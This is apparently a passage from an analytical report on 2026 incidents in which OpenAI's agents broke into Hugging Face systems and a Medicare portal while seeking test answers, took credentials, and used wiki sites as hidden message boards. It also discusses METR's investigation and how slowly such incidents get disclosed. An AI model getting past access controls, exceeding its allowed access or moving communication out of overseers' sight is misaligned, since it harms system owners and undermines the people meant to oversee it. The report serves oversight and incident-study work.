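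The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because no one had asked the agent to hack anything. It was working on a research question about health spending when it met an access control, and in Albanese's words it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The case shows that a test can end in a break-in even when it isn't about hacking, but it isn't evidence about what customers' agents do, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

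The damage was small in both cases. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. One of its staff told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. In Australia the agent read program files and aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that it had opened patient records. The Medicare incident was minor compared with what human criminals have done to Australians in recent years. Cyprus Mail's list of these crimes includes the theft of health claims and personal data from the insurer Medibank, which affected 9.7 million people.

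The harm stayed small mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. In the Medicare case, where no one intervened, that is the whole explanation. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production machines and obtained credentials for databases, internal messaging and source code. They had taken the dataset they were after before the company shut them out, and they would apparently have had time to wipe the databases instead. The incidents are fairly reassuring about what the agents were inclined to do, but they suggest that people were poorly equipped to stop them.

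The companies learned from what happened. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack, paused some of its training and brought in outside investigators. Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. By comparison, the SEC took more than 14 months to publish its findings on Knight Capital. If reports usually came out as quickly as the two in August, developers could apply the lessons to their next model, and there would be much less reason to worry about slow institutions.

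The September incident came less than four weeks after those reports. It appears to have been much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed it within days. It was partly a failure of the new controls and partly a case of monitoring catching an agent that tested its restrictions.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, carried out the independent investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June and the response on 19 July fall outside that week. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for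 the dates that matter most in working out who noticed what, though the dates are unflattering to OpenAI, which is a reason to believe them.

METR wants independent investigators to have deeper access after serious incidents, so that they can trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but narrower ones to supply basic facts sooner.

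### Incidents that nobody has reported

OpenAI found the Medicare incident because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to look. Without that attack, the record of the agent's visit might still be unread among billions of others, and Services Australia would not know that its portal had a security flaw.

Journalists brought another incident to light when Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German site earlier in the year. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed one, the EU code, but acknowledges that a dormant wiki full of agents' notes doesn't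 fit any of the code's categories of harm. A company could therefore meet every current deadline without ever disclosing such a case.

Counting only disclosed incidents makes oversight look faster than it is. Suppose that ten incidents happened on 30 June. Companies found six of them after ten days each, and by 1 December nobody had found the other four. The average delay among the known cases is ten days. The remaining four have gone unnoticed for 154 days so far, so the average for all ten is at least

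(6 × 10 + 4 × 154) ÷ 10 ≈ 68 days

The same effect distorts comparisons over time. A September incident that takes six months to find won't appear in any table until March, so the earlier tables include only the September incidents that were found sooner. That helps explain why the gap between an incident and its disclosure seems to shrink from months to days between April and September, though companies may well have also become more forthcoming after the summer.
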